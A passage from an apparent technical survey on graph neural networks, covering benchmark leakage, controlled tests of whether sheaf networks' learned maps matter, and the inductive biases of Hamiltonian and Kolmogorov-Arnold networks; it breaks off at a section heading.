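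In September 2026, Banihashem, JafariRaviz and colleagues still put the original graphs in the main table of *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* and the cleaned ones in an appendix, on the grounds that the original splits are standard. They ran all the models themselves, so the two sets of results are easy to compare. ACM-GCN and GREAD are specialised networks.

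| Model | Squirrel, original | Squirrel, cleaned | Chameleon, original | Chameleon, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 30.1 | 34.8 | 42.9 | 35.6 |
| ACM-GCN | 54.1 | 35.9 | 67.3 | 38.9 |
| GREAD | 58.2 | 41.0 | 70.5 | 44.0 |
| Their linear model | 41.7 | 40.4 | 55.1 | 41.1 |
| Their best non-linear model | 41.8 | 44.6 | 56.2 | 45.4 |

ACM-GCN's lead over GCN on Squirrel falls from 24 points to about 1. GREAD keeps a lead of about 6 points, so some of its advantage seems to be real.

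The main table makes Banihashem and colleagues' own model look worse, since the model trails GREAD by 16 points on the original Squirrel but leads by 3.6 on the cleaned one. Habit therefore seems a better explanation than self-interest. Their 1.4-point lead on the cleaned Chameleon is weak evidence because it is about the size of the standard errors, and they tried around twenty activation functions (the non-linear step applied at each node). Their main table lists only those that scored best on some test set. If they chose the ones in the appendix the same way, the lead is partly a result of selection.

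*Gumbel-MPNN* (2025) defends using the original graphs, provided they are not the only test, arguing that memorising part of the training set can be a useful ability. That is reasonable for a benchmark labelled as a memory test, but people have used these two graphs to judge how well networks handle heterophily. In the paper's appendix, an MLP is the strongest method on the cleaned Squirrel graph.

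### Leakage in other fields

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage more broadly than test answers reaching the model. For them it is any false relationship between inputs and target that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. They distinguish eight types in three groups:

- **Training and test data are not properly separate.** There may be no test set, researchers may preprocess the two parts together or select features on both, or the dataset may contain duplicates, as Squirrel does.
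- **The model uses a feature it should not have.** One study used blood-pressure medication to predict high blood pressure.
- **The test set does not match the claim.** It may contain data from before the training period, it may depend on the training data (as when the same patients appear in both), or it may be a biased sample.

Deciding what data a model may use can take judgement. For example, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a puzzle-solving network, trains on the worked examples of its evaluation puzzles.

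In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews reporting leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers, a count they call a lower bound. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. Both figures are counts, not rates, and exclude research on machine-learning methods, so they don't cover graph benchmarks.

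They also reran published predictions of civil war. Every paper in their review that claimed a large advantage for complex models over logistic regression had leakage. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

### Labels from the future

Some models gain more from a leak than others, so a leak can reverse a ranking as well as inflate scores. *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* (2026) reports 32 such reversals among models for linked database tables. In 24 of them, the models' scores differed by more than 0.005 both with and without the leak.

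A leak of this kind also affected the public leaderboard of the Temporal Graph Benchmark. In four of the benchmark's datasets, a model predicts how a node's future activity will be divided among other nodes, for example how a listener's plays will be divided among music genres. Simple averages of past labels often beat graph networks on these datasets, and the leading learned model, NAVIS, generalises such averages.

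Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard*, checked when those labels become known. On three of the datasets, each label is supposed to describe the following week but describes a single day about five days ahead. The evaluation code gives the label to the model as soon as it scores the prediction. On the Reddit dataset, a model predicting Saturday on Monday can therefore already have the true answers for Monday to Friday. On the fourth dataset, yearly trade between countries, the code gives the model all of a year's trade before it has to predict that year. Adding up the trade gives a perfect score of 1.000, which falls to 0.855 without the leak.

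Wang and colleagues held back each label until its day was over and retrained the models. On the cryptocurrency dataset, the version of NAVIS that uses past labels fell from 0.513 to 0.439, and from joint first to seventh of eight methods. The version that uses only interactions stayed at 0.444, and a plain moving average of past labels beat both with 0.451. On all three daily datasets, the interaction-only version overtook the one that uses past labels.

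Wang and colleagues blended simple averages, fitting only the mixing weights, and their blend came first on all three, ahead of NAVIS by 0.004 to 0.010. That margin is less reliable than the drop in NAVIS's scores, because they refitted the blend after removing the leak but kept NAVIS's old settings.

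## Sheaf neural networks: learned, relied upon or necessary

Sheaf networks, which also target graphs with dissimilar neighbours, do not assume that a feature means the same thing at every node. They transform each neighbour's features before combining them, and the transformation can differ from link to link. The networks learn these transformations during training, and the main question about the design is whether the transformations are worth learning.

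### Stalks and restriction maps

A *cellular sheaf* on a graph consists of:

- a vector space for every node, called the node's stalk;
- a vector space for every edge, called the edge's stalk;
- a linear map from a node's stalk to an edge's stalk, called a restriction map, for every edge and each of its two end nodes.

In practice all the spaces have the same small dimension d, so each map is a d-by-d matrix. In *Sheaf-MPNN*, a software library for these networks, Borgi, Severino and colleagues (2026) explain the idea with an analogy about opinions. Each node is a person with a private opinion, each edge is a conversation between two people, and the restriction map turns a private opinion into what that person says in that conversation. Two neighbours agree if they say the same thing, even if their private opinions differ.

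The *sheaf Laplacian* adds up the disagreements around a node. If x_v is the vector at node v, and F_v and F_u are the two maps of the edge between v and its neighbour u, then

(Lx)_v = Σ F_vᵀ (F_v x_v − F_u x_u),

where the sum runs over all of v's edges. The bracket is the disagreement on one edge, and F_vᵀ carries it back into v's own space. If every map is the identity, the formula becomes Σ (x_v − x_u), which is the ordinary graph Laplacian. Subtracting a fraction of that from x_v moves the node towards its neighbours' average, much as GCN does. An ordinary graph network is therefore a sheaf network with identity maps.

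Suppose two linked nodes from different classes have values 0.6 and 0.2, and a step subtracts half the Laplacian's output at each node. With identity maps, both nodes move to 0.4 and can no longer be told apart. If the first node's map is 1 and the second's is −1, the disagreement is 0.6 − (−0.2) = 0.8, and the step moves the nodes to 0.2 and −0.2. These values agree under the sheaf's maps but have opposite signs, so a classifier can tell the nodes apart.

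*Neural Sheaf Diffusion* (Bodnar, Di Giovanni and colleagues, 2022) introduced networks that learn the maps. In every layer, a small learned function takes the features of an edge's two end nodes and outputs the edge's maps. The maps can be diagonal matrices (which only scale each coordinate), orthogonal matrices (which rotate or reflect) or general matrices.

### What the theory promised

Repeating the diffusion step moves the nodes toward a state with no disagreement on any edge. Bodnar and colleagues asked which classes a linear classifier could separate in that limiting state.

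Suppose a connected graph has two classes of equal size and every edge joins one class to the other. If the stalks are one-dimensional and each edge has the same map at both ends, a case that includes the usual weighted graph Laplacians, diffusion provably can never separate the classes. If the maps at the two ends may have opposite signs, diffusion can separate two classes on any connected graph, for almost any starting features. One-dimensional stalks are never enough for three or more classes. With stalks of dimension d, diagonal maps are enough when d is at least the number of classes, and orthogonal maps can handle up to 2d classes when d is 2 or 4.

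Bodnar and colleagues conclude that any node-classification task reduces to diffusion with the right sheaf. Their proof for two classes builds that sheaf by giving one sign to the nodes in class A and the other to the nodes in class B, which requires already knowing the labels. The theorem shows that good maps exist, but training may not find them. It also applies to infinite depth, and Bodnar and colleagues point out that it doesn't contradict other work in which shallow GCNs do well on heterophilous graphs.

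In Bodnar and colleagues' experiment on an artificial two-class graph, the network learned a sign flip on every edge, as the theory predicts. Sheaf networks also came first on five of the six most heterophilous real graphs. On Texas, one of the small university websites, the best sheaf network scored 86.0%, compared with 80.8% for an MLP and 55.1% for GCN. The baseline scores came from earlier papers.

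### Fixing every map to the identity

The obvious control is a sheaf network with fixed maps. *On the Necessity of Learnable Sheaf Laplacians* (Hernandez Caralt, Gonzalez i Catala and colleagues, 2026) set every map to the identity and kept the rest of the design. Pietro Liò co-wrote both this paper and *Neural Sheaf Diffusion*, so the challenge came partly from inside the field.

| Graph | GCN, as quoted in 2022 | Best sheaf network of 2022 | Identity maps |
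|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 55.1 | 86.0 | 88.0 |
| Wisconsin | 51.8 | 89.4 | 88.8 |
| Cornell | 60.5 | 86.5 | 86.0 |
| Squirrel | 53.4 | 56.3 | 53.3 |
| Chameleon | 64.8 | 68.7 | 67.4 |

GCN in effect uses identity maps too, so the 33-point gap between the first and last columns on Texas must come from something other than learned maps, such as residual (skip) connections or better settings.

Hernandez Caralt and colleagues compared the identity network with eight kinds of published sheaf network, in 36 comparisons. The learned maps outperformed the identity network by more than its standard deviation in only one comparison, on Squirrel, and underperformed it by more than that in five.

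This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the rivals' scores are the published ones and the identity network may have been tuned more carefully. Texas has only about 37 test nodes, and its scores vary by four or five points between splits, which could easily hide a real advantage of two or three points. Squirrel and Chameleon contain many duplicates, and on both graphs the identity network used an optional setting that alters the maps slightly. The old benchmarks gave little reason to think the learned maps helped, but they were too small and too faulty to rule out a benefit.

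Hernandez Caralt and colleagues also tested the theory directly. Sheaves were supposed to prevent *oversmoothing*, where repeated averaging makes all nodes alike. They measured the Rayleigh quotient,

R(x) = xᵀLx / xᵀx,

which gives the disagreement between linked nodes relative to the size of their vectors. They computed it with the learned maps and again with identity maps. If the theory describes trained networks, disagreement through the learned maps should shrink towards zero while the plain difference between neighbours stays large. In the trained sheaf networks, disagreement was generally larger through the learned maps than without them. The identity networks didn't appear to oversmooth any more than the others.

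Hernandez Caralt and colleagues cite a proof that residual connections and normalisation can prevent oversmoothing on their own. The main argument for learning the maps was a theorem about infinite depth, but the networks had at most five layers, so it is not very surprising that the theorem fails to describe them.

### Three stages

Liu (2026), in *Learned, Relied Upon, or Necessary?*, ran a much more careful test, on the five larger graphs that Platonov and colleagues collected to replace the faulty ones. The network was deep neural sheaf diffusion, a recent variant, with eight layers and stalks of dimension 8. Liu asks three separate questions about its maps:

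- **Learned.** Did training change the weights that produce the maps? Liu measures how far they moved from their starting values.
- **Relied upon.** Does the trained network need its maps? Liu freezes all the weights, then replaces every map with the identity, shuffles the maps between edges, or gives every edge the layer's average maps.
- **Necessary.** Does the full network beat simpler ones that train from scratch? Liu retrains seven alternatives and calls the maps necessary only if the full network beats all seven.

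The second stage is a frozen ablation, and the third is a set of retrained ablations. Liu trained the full network on ten splits of each graph, which gave 50 trained networks, or checkpoints. Training changed the map-producing weights in all 50, and identity maps and shuffling each lowered the test score of every checkpoint.

The table shows the average change in score, in percentage points of accuracy for the first two graphs and of ROC AUC for the others.

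| Graph | Frozen, identity maps | Frozen, shuffled maps | Retrained with identity maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-Empire | −32.3 | −26.0 | −7.0 |
| Amazon-Ratings | −23.7 | −12.6 | −4.7 |
| Questions | −12.2 | −2.5 | −4.2 |
| Tolokers | −19.4 | −9.4 | −0.6 |
| Minesweeper | −37.1 | −11.0 | +1.0 |

Minesweeper has the largest loss in the frozen test, but it is also the only graph where a network trained without learned maps does better than one trained with them. Someone who ran only the frozen test would wrongly conclude that the maps were most valuable on Minesweeper.

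### Why a frozen test overstates need

Suppose a node receives one message x, a map T transforms it, and a linear readout with weights w turns the result into the score wᵀTx. If we replace T with the identity and freeze w, the score becomes wᵀx, which may be badly wrong. But a network trained without the map could learn the weights Tᵀw, which give exactly the original scores. The frozen network therefore relies on T, even though a network trained without T could do just as well.

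Doing without the maps is harder when a node has several neighbours, because one readout has to work for messages that arrive in different coordinates. Liu proves a theorem about this case, in which each neighbour sends a noisy signal whose sign gives the class, but each signal points in a different direction. Correct maps would rotate the signals to point in the same direction before the network averages them. Let c be the signal-to-noise ratio of that aligned average, and Φ the standard normal distribution function.

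Take two neighbours whose signals are at right angles, one along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1), with c = 2.

1. **Maps in place.** Both signals point along (1, 0), and so does the readout. It picks up the full signal, and accuracy is Φ(2) = 0.977.
2. **Maps removed, readout frozen.** The average signal is now (0.5, 0.5). The readout still points along (1, 0), so it picks up only 0.5 of the signal. Accuracy is Φ(2 × 0.5) = Φ(1) = 0.841.
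3. **Maps removed, readout refitted.** The new readout points along the diagonal and picks up the whole length of (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.707. Accuracy is Φ(2 × 0.707) = Φ(1.41) = 0.921.

The noise has the same distribution in all three cases because rotation doesn't change it. The maps are worth 13.6 points by the frozen test, but only 5.6 points after refitting. The other 8 points were lost because the old readout was pointing in the wrong direction.

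In this model the frozen loss is never smaller than the loss after refitting. The two are equal when the signals cancel completely, for example when two neighbours' signals point in opposite directions. In that case no readout can recover anything, so the maps are necessary.

The gap can be much larger than in the example. In one of Liu's simulations with eight neighbours, removing the maps from a frozen network cut accuracy from 100% to 14.9%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the average signal then pointed away from the readout. A readout retrained without maps scored 98.8%.

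In another simulation, all the signals already pointed the same way, so the task did not require maps. Liu trained the maps and the readout together from the class labels. Replacing the learned maps with the identity still cut average accuracy from 99.8% to 77.3%, because the maps and the readout had come to depend on each other during training. A network retrained without maps scored 99.9%.

The first stage, whether the maps were learned, is weaker still. Liu shows that with a linear readout, d(d − 1) of the d² degrees of freedom in a map have no effect on the scores, or 30 out of 36 when d = 6. A map can therefore change a lot in training without changing any prediction, although some non-linear readouts remove this freedom.

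A frozen test of a real network can also understate how much the network needs separate maps for each edge. On Questions, the frozen network lost only 1.9 points when every edge used the layer's average maps, but a network trained from scratch with one shared pair of maps per layer lost 4.3. Liu's inequality applies to removing ideal maps from a simple linear model, so it doesn't guarantee the direction of the error in a deep network.

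### The seven retrained controls

Identity maps remove several things at once, including parameters, the freedom to mix coordinates, and differences between edges. Liu's other controls remove these separately. An "adapter" is a small MLP that acts on each node individually and brings the parameter count back to within half a percent of the full network's. Every design had the same four candidate learning rates on every split.

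| Maps during training | Roman-Empire | Amazon-Ratings | Questions | Tolokers | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full: a general matrix for each end of each edge | 84.5 | 47.8 | 77.2 | 84.6 | 93.5 |
| Identity | 77.4 | 43.1 | 73.0 | 84.1 | 94.5 |
| Identity plus adapter | 79.5 | 42.2 | 73.9 | 83.9 | 94.5 |
| Diagonal matrices | 81.6 | 46.1 | 75.2 | 84.0 | 93.8 |
| One shared pair per layer | 77.9 | 44.6 | 72.9 | 84.0 | 94.8 |
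| Shared pair plus adapter | 80.5 | 43.5 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 94.6 |
| Each edge gets another edge's maps, fixed | 71.9 | 45.4 | 77.6 | 84.4 | 90.5 |
| The same, reshuffled at every pass | 77.7 | 47.6 | 77.5 | 84.9 | 92.6 |

On Minesweeper, using one shared pair of maps per layer raised the score from 93.47 to 94.82 and cut the number of map parameters from 132,096 to 1,024. The graph is a regular grid on which every edge means the same thing, so it makes sense that separate maps for each edge add nothing.

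On Roman-Empire, the full network beat all seven controls. It beat the closest, which used diagonal matrices, by 2.87 points (±0.6 after correcting for seven comparisons). The dataset's nodes are words, and 95% of the links join words with different syntactic roles. In every layer, the ordered pair of roles explains about half the variation in the learned transformations. This fits the original idea of a sheaf well, since the link from an adjective to its noun plausibly needs different treatment from the link between a verb and its subject.

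The other three graphs are harder to interpret. On Amazon-Ratings and Questions, sharing one pair of maps lowered the score by three or four points, so differences between the maps seem to help. But when each edge was given another edge's maps at random, with a new shuffle at every pass, the network stayed within 0.3 points of the full network on these two graphs and on Tolokers. Liu averages this control's output over eight shuffles, but a separate check shows that averaging adds very little, so it doesn't explain the close scores. Any benefit from varied maps on these graphs therefore doesn't depend on matching each map to its own edge. Liu doesn't claim that the two designs are equivalent, because that would have required fixing a tolerance in advance.

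On Amazon-Ratings the full network also has the highest average of the eight designs, but it leads the reshuffled maps by only 0.2 points, with a margin of error of 0.5. It clearly beats all seven controls only on Roman-Empire. Liu says that "necessary" is relative to these controls, and all of them are sheaf networks. Platonov and colleagues' modified attention network, which has no sheaf, scored 88.8 on Roman-Empire, although in a different set-up.

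The result also depends on the kind of sheaf network. Liu ran the original 2022 design on Roman-Empire and Minesweeper at its usual learning rate, and identity maps plus an adapter beat learned general maps on all ten splits of both graphs. On Roman-Empire, the median score was 80.3 with identity maps plus an adapter and 75.8 with general maps. General maps were unstable at that learning rate, which Liu did not tune, so poor tuning may explain some of the gap.

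How much the trained maps varied between edges did not predict whether a task needed them. The maps varied less on Questions than on any other graph, yet sharing them hurt performance there. They varied more than twice as much on Minesweeper, where sharing them helped.

### Holonomy and triangle counting

Sheaf networks also offer a more specific mechanism, which Grover and Bourgerie (2026) tested in *Do Sheaf Neural Networks Use Holonomy?* Suppose every map is a rotation of the plane. A vector carried around a triangle may return to its starting node rotated. The combined rotation around a loop is the loop's *holonomy*, and Grover and Bourgerie call its angle the twist. For example, if the triangle's edges rotate the vector by 10, 15 and 20 degrees, the twist is 45 degrees.

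In principle this could help a network count triangles, which ordinary message passing can't do in general. On a lone triangle, a signal can return to its starting node after three steps in either direction. One direction rotates it by the twist θ and the other by −θ, so together they multiply the signal by 2 cos θ, instead of by 2 as in a network without twist. But in a connected graph with planar rotations, a single twisted loop makes all zeros the only state without disagreement, which removes the states on which the class-separation theory depends.

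Grover and Bourgerie trained three-layer networks to predict the logarithm of the number of triangles in artificial graphs. They used the same rotations in all three layers to make the loop products available. After training, the average twist was about 1 degree with 30 training graphs and about 45 degrees with 3,000, so the networks did learn holonomy.

They then froze the networks and tried three replacements:

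- **Flat.** New rotations, derived from the learned ones, with no twist around any loop.
- **Shuffled.** The learned rotations, assigned to different edges.
- **Identity.** No rotation on any edge.

With 30 or 100 training graphs, the replacements made almost no difference. With 1,000, they raised the mean squared error by 1.53, 1.67 and 1.96 respectively. Because of how the target is scaled, always guessing the training average gives an error of about 1, so the altered networks did worse than that.

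The retrained control again led to a different conclusion. Networks trained with identity maps could outperform those with learned rotations, and their error with 3,000 graphs was 0.179. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression and an even simpler control, reached an error of 0.053 from 30 training graphs, using only statistics about how many neighbours the nodes have. A network that received every triangle in its input, also trained on 30 graphs, had an error of 0.203. The task hardly requires counting triangles, because the answer can be closely predicted from the number of neighbours.

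Grover and Bourgerie removed this shortcut by using random graphs in which every node has exactly six neighbours. The networks still developed twist, but their predictions were about as accurate as guessing the average. Across 20 networks trained on the main task, those with more twist did not count more accurately either. Twist was positively correlated with error (0.33), but the correlation was not significant.

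The flat replacement doesn't isolate holonomy, as Grover and Bourgerie acknowledge, because removing holonomy also changes the individual rotations and everything the later layers compute from them. The frozen tests therefore show only that the trained networks depend on which rotation belongs to which edge. The results on regular graphs are stronger evidence against the mechanism, since holonomy was available there and the networks learned it, but they still could not count.

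### Fourteen datasets of new graphs

Most tests of sheaf networks use a single graph with some labels hidden. Many applications need a network that works on graphs it has never seen, such as new molecules. In *Benchmarking Sheaf Neural Networks for Inductive Tasks*, Fiorini, Coppola and Liò (2026) ran 1,890 experiments on 14 datasets that test this. They compared 18 combinations of map type, stalk dimension and the way messages spread. They also varied six ordinary components around the sheaf layer, such as residual connections, normalisation and dropout (switching off random units during training).

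When runs were ranked within each dataset, the ordinary components explained 26.7% of the variation in rank, compared with 21.1% for all 18 sheaf designs together. On all 14 datasets, removing residual connections hurt performance and removing dropout improved it. With one sheaf design fixed across all datasets and only the components tuned, the average score was 0.991 on a scale where the best run on each dataset gets 1. When tuning is limited, it should therefore focus on the components.

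Among the sheaf designs, the type of map mattered most. General matrices beat orthogonal ones on 13 of the 14 datasets, although orthogonal maps had done best overall in the 2022 paper. Fiorini and colleagues suggest that because orthogonal maps can't shrink a message, they make it hard for a network to filter out messages from an unhelpful neighbour. Larger stalks also helped, but no more on datasets that need long-range information than on the others, so they seem to act as general extra capacity.

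Fiorini and colleagues then trained the best designs in full and compared them with published results for other networks. The sheaf networks did not match the strongest of these on any dataset. On CLUSTER, where the task is to find communities, the best sheaf network scored 78.4% and the strongest other network scored 80.0%. On ZINC, a set of molecules, the best sheaf network had an error of 0.088, compared with 0.057 for the strongest other network. The sheaf networks came closest on the four datasets where all the other methods scored about the same, so coming close there means little.

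These experiments don't include identity maps, so they can't be used to measure how much the learned maps add. The shared protocol may also have sometimes been unfair to sheaf networks. On one dataset of protein networks, the required type of normalisation reduced the sheaf networks' validation accuracy to 11% or less, while ordinary networks reached 81–83% under the same protocol. Removing the normalisation restored the sheaf networks' performance.

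### Tasks where the maps help

The best controlled evidence in favour of learned maps comes from pooling, which merges groups of nodes into single nodes so that a network can work at a coarser scale. Pooling usually averages the features in each group. *Hierarchical Pooling for Sheaf Neural Networks* (Naddeo, Abate and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the learned maps to carry every node's features into the space of one reference node and averages them there.

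They built an artificial task that needs this. Each graph has four groups of 16 nodes. Each group has two halves whose features have opposite signs, so a plain average is near zero. The label depends on how the hidden signs of the four groups compare, and guessing would score 25%. With the grouping and final readout held fixed, plain averaging scored 46.2% and averaging after transport through the maps scored 93.5%. An MLP that applied the same transformation to every node before averaging scored 48.0%, so an extra non-linear layer did not make up for the missing maps.

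When Naddeo and colleagues picked the reference node at random, accuracy fell to 49.9%, because the node then came from different halves in different groups and the signs no longer matched.

This is a good test because the alternatives were trained under the same conditions and differed only in how they aligned the features. But the task was designed around a sign flip, which the maps are well suited to handle. On a second artificial task, which required copying a label from one end of a chain to the other past misleading labels, transport scored 87.5% and the shared MLP 65.5%.

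The advantage nearly disappears on real data. Naddeo and colleagues tested on US Senate votes whether a network could tell party-line votes from those where the parties' wings crossed party lines, given only the senators' ideological positions relative to the bill. Transport scored 88.5% and the shared MLP 87.6%, with standard deviations of 1.9 and 1.4. On standard graph-classification datasets, pooling with transport helped on one protein dataset and hurt on another. On node classification, the largest gains over an unpooled sheaf network were about one point, on Chameleon and Squirrel. The duplicates in those two datasets make gains of that size hard to interpret.

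*Sheaf Neural Networks on SPD Manifolds* (Peng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vector at each node with a matrix, which can record how the directions of an atom's bonds vary together, and reports the best results on six of seven standard molecular datasets. Its network keeps 97% of its performance at 32 layers, where oversmoothing would be a greater risk than in the five-layer networks above. However, the network combines the sheaf with a second, ordinary graph network that processes the atoms' features, so its overall scores don't measure the sheaf's contribution separately.

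## Hamiltonian and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks: finding the useful ingredient

The retrained controls for sheaf networks tested how a model performs without one of its structures. An experimenter can also do the reverse, adding one ingredient of an elaborate design to a plain network and checking whether this produces the same gain. If the plain network catches up, the rest of the design wasn't necessary for the gain, at least on those tasks. Researchers have tried this with Hamiltonian and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks.

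### Learning an energy function

Hamiltonian mechanics describes a moving system by its positions q, its momenta p and a single function H(q, p), which is usually the total energy. Hamilton's equations give the motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p,  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

For a mass on a frictionless spring, with mass and spring constant both 1, H = ½q² + ½p². The equations become dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q, so the point (q, p) moves round a circle. H stays constant because dH/dt = q·p + p·(−q) = 0.

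The plain way to learn such a system is a *neural ODE*, a network that takes the current state and outputs its rates of change. A numerical solver adds these up over time, so small errors accumulate. Suppose the network has learned dq/dt = p − 0.01q and dp/dt = −q − 0.01p. The errors are only about one percent, but they turn the circle into an inward spiral, and after 16 oscillations the radius is down to 37% of its starting value.

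*Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski, 2019) trains a network to output a single number, the learned energy, and computes the rates of change from its derivatives. These rates follow Hamilton's equations, which keep the learned energy constant, so no setting of the weights can produce the spiral above. On the mass-spring system, the two kinds of network fitted individual data points about equally well, but over long simulations the energy drifted with the plain network and stayed roughly constant with the Hamiltonian one. The design assumes that something is conserved, so it can't represent friction without an extra component.

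### Separating the biases

The natural explanation is that Hamiltonian networks do better because they conserve energy. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, point out that the design bundles together several biases. Besides modelling rates of change, which a neural ODE does too, there are three:

- Energy conservation: the network keeps its own learned energy constant.
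- Symplectic structure: the motion preserves areas in the space of positions and momenta, so there are no points that attract or repel all nearby paths.
- Second-order dynamics: position changes only through velocity, and forces act only on the velocity.

The third enters when H is a kinetic term plus a potential V(q), as in many later versions of the network.

Gruver and colleagues used simulated multi-link pendulums, described by joint angles, and spring pendulums, described by x-y coordinates. The models had to predict motion for 20 times as long as the training trajectories. The comparisons of second-order structure used five seeds, and the results appear in charts, not tables.

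When each model's energy error was plotted against its error in predicting the state, both kinds of network fell along the same line, so at a given prediction error the Hamiltonian network conserved energy no better than the other. A Hamiltonian network conserves the energy function it has learned, which can differ from the true one. Training only matches the slopes of the learned and true functions, and small errors in slope can add up to a large difference in value.

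For symplectic structure, they moved the ingredient. If J is the fixed matrix that swaps positions and momenta and flips one sign, and DF is the matrix of derivatives of the network's output F, then F is Hamiltonian exactly when J·DF is symmetric. They added the penalty

‖(J·DF)ᵀ − J·DF‖²

to the training loss of a neural ODE. Even at the best penalty strength, predictions barely improved. On systems with more than a couple of moving parts, the models that came closest to being symplectic tended to predict worse.

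The second-order bias did transfer. Gruver and colleagues fixed dq/dt = v in a neural ODE and let the network learn only the acceleration. This closed most of the gap to the Hamiltonian network, and on the spring pendulums the modified neural ODE performed slightly better. In the spring example, fixing dq/dt = p removes the error in the first equation, and after 16 oscillations the radius is 60% of its starting value instead of 37%. The energy still drifts, but more slowly, because only the second equation still contains an error.

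### Where the Hamiltonian form still helps

With joint angles, a gap remained. Gruver and colleagues attribute it to the complexity of the function each network has to learn. In those coordinates the energy is a fairly short formula, but its derivatives have many more terms, so learning the energy and differentiating it is easier than learning the accelerations directly. The symplectic penalty can't provide this benefit, because a penalised neural ODE still has to learn the longer formula for the accelerations.

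There were other exceptions. On two of three additional systems, a rotor and a pendulum with magnets, the plain neural ODE beat both of the more structured models. On simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator with contacts and motors, the Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs, and the second-order version did much better than either. Some of its lead may come from the integrator, though, because the second-order version updated positions with the average of the old and new velocities, a more accurate integration step than the plain model had.

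*Unifying physical systems' inductive biases in neural ODE using dynamics constraints* (Lim and Kasim, 2022) added essentially the same symplectic penalty to a neural ODE, with a large improvement. On a mass-spring system, the median energy error fell from 0.086 to 0.0017, compared with 0.0065 for a Hamiltonian network. On a single pendulum, the plain neural ODE's simulation overflowed, while the penalised one had an error of 0.024 and the Hamiltonian network 0.015.

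The two results may not conflict, because Lim and Kasim measured energy and Gruver and colleagues measured the state. If a network has learned H = ½q² + ½·1.02p² for the spring, its predicted path is a closed ellipse, so the true energy never strays by more than about 2%. But the predicted motion is about 1% too fast, so after 50 oscillations the mass is on the wrong side. A symplectic constraint keeps the path from spiraling but doesn't correct this timing error. Lim and Kasim also used simple systems with one moving part each, and Gruver and colleagues had the least evidence against the penalty on such systems.

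A more recent test is harder to reconcile with the second-order explanation. In *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*, Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026) trained a Hamiltonian network and a plain one on the same pendulum data with the same solver. The networks had 8,577 and 8,642 weights respectively. After about 16 periods, averaged over five seeds, the Hamiltonian network's energy had drifted 42 times less than the plain network's, and its squared trajectory error was 15.8 times smaller. Its energy error stopped growing within the first period. With only eight training trajectories, however, the plain network fitted the rates of change about twice as well.

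Neither network had the second-order bias, because Kemunto and colleagues did not split H into kinetic and potential parts. The Hamiltonian form therefore seems to help by itself on a pendulum. Here the learned energy also matched the true energy to within 0.02% of the true energy's range, so conserving the learned energy nearly conserved the true one. But they didn't test a plain network with second-order dynamics, which might have done equally well.

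Symplectic structure has a clearer role in molecular simulation, where chemists usually want long-run averages rather than each atom's exact path. In *Learning the action for long-time-step simulations of molecular dynamics*, Bigi, Spies and Ceriotti (2025) trained a network to advance the simulation by a fixed time in one step. For liquid water they used steps of 2 femtoseconds, eight times as long as in the reference simulation. Energy drifted, and the oxygen and hydrogen atoms settled at different temperatures, which is physically wrong.

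They then trained a second network whose output defines a symplectic step, and found each step by repeatedly refining the first network's prediction. With more rounds of refinement, the energy drift and the temperature gap shrank, and the water's structure and rate of diffusion approached the reference values. The second network adds capacity as well as symplectic structure, so the comparison isn't a matched control, but extra capacity alone would not obviously equalise the temperatures. The correction also makes each step take considerably more computation.

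### The Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem

The second design starts from a theorem about functions of several variables. Any continuous function f of n inputs, each between 0 and 1, has the form

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p) ),

where q runs from 1 to 2n + 1, p runs from 1 to n, and every Φ and φ is a continuous function of one variable. For two inputs, that means ten inner functions and five outer ones. The same inner functions work for every f, as Ismailov (2024) stresses in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature*, and only the outer functions change. Multiplication gives a feel for how this is possible, since xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)² uses only addition, subtraction and squaring.

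The curves in the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem aren't simple, so the theorem doesn't reduce learning a complicated function to learning a few simple curves. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), inner functions with continuous derivatives can't satisfy the theorem. The outer functions can also vary wildly even when the target function f is smooth, as Schmidt-Hieber (2020) notes in *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited*. Girosi and Poggio raised such objections in 1989, and Kůrková replied soon afterwards that a network only needs to approximate f, and that smooth inner functions are enough for this.

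A network that can approximate a function with few units may still be hard to train. Ismailov proves that an ordinary MLP with a suitable smooth activation function can approximate any continuous function of n inputs with only 2n + 1 units in its second hidden layer, the same number as in the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem. His activation function contains every polynomial with rational coefficients, each on its own interval of the number line. The network fits a curve by shifting the input to the right interval, and it is hard to see how gradient descent would find that interval.

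Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, knew about these objections and used the theorem as inspiration. In their Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN, every edge has its own learned curve and every node adds up its inputs. Each curve is a fixed smooth function plus a *B-spline*, a chain of polynomial pieces joined smoothly at grid points. A KAN can have any number of layers, although its designers knew of no version of the theorem that covers deeper networks.

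*KAN: Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* proves an error bound for the deeper networks. If f can be built from layers of sufficiently smooth one-variable functions, then splines of degree k on G intervals can approximate it with an error of at most C·G^−(k+1), for some constant C. With cubic splines, doubling the number of intervals cuts the bound by a factor of 16, however many inputs there are, though C may grow with their number. The proof assumes that a smooth layered form exists, and doesn't show that an image classifier has one or that training would find it.

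### Moving the splines into an MLP

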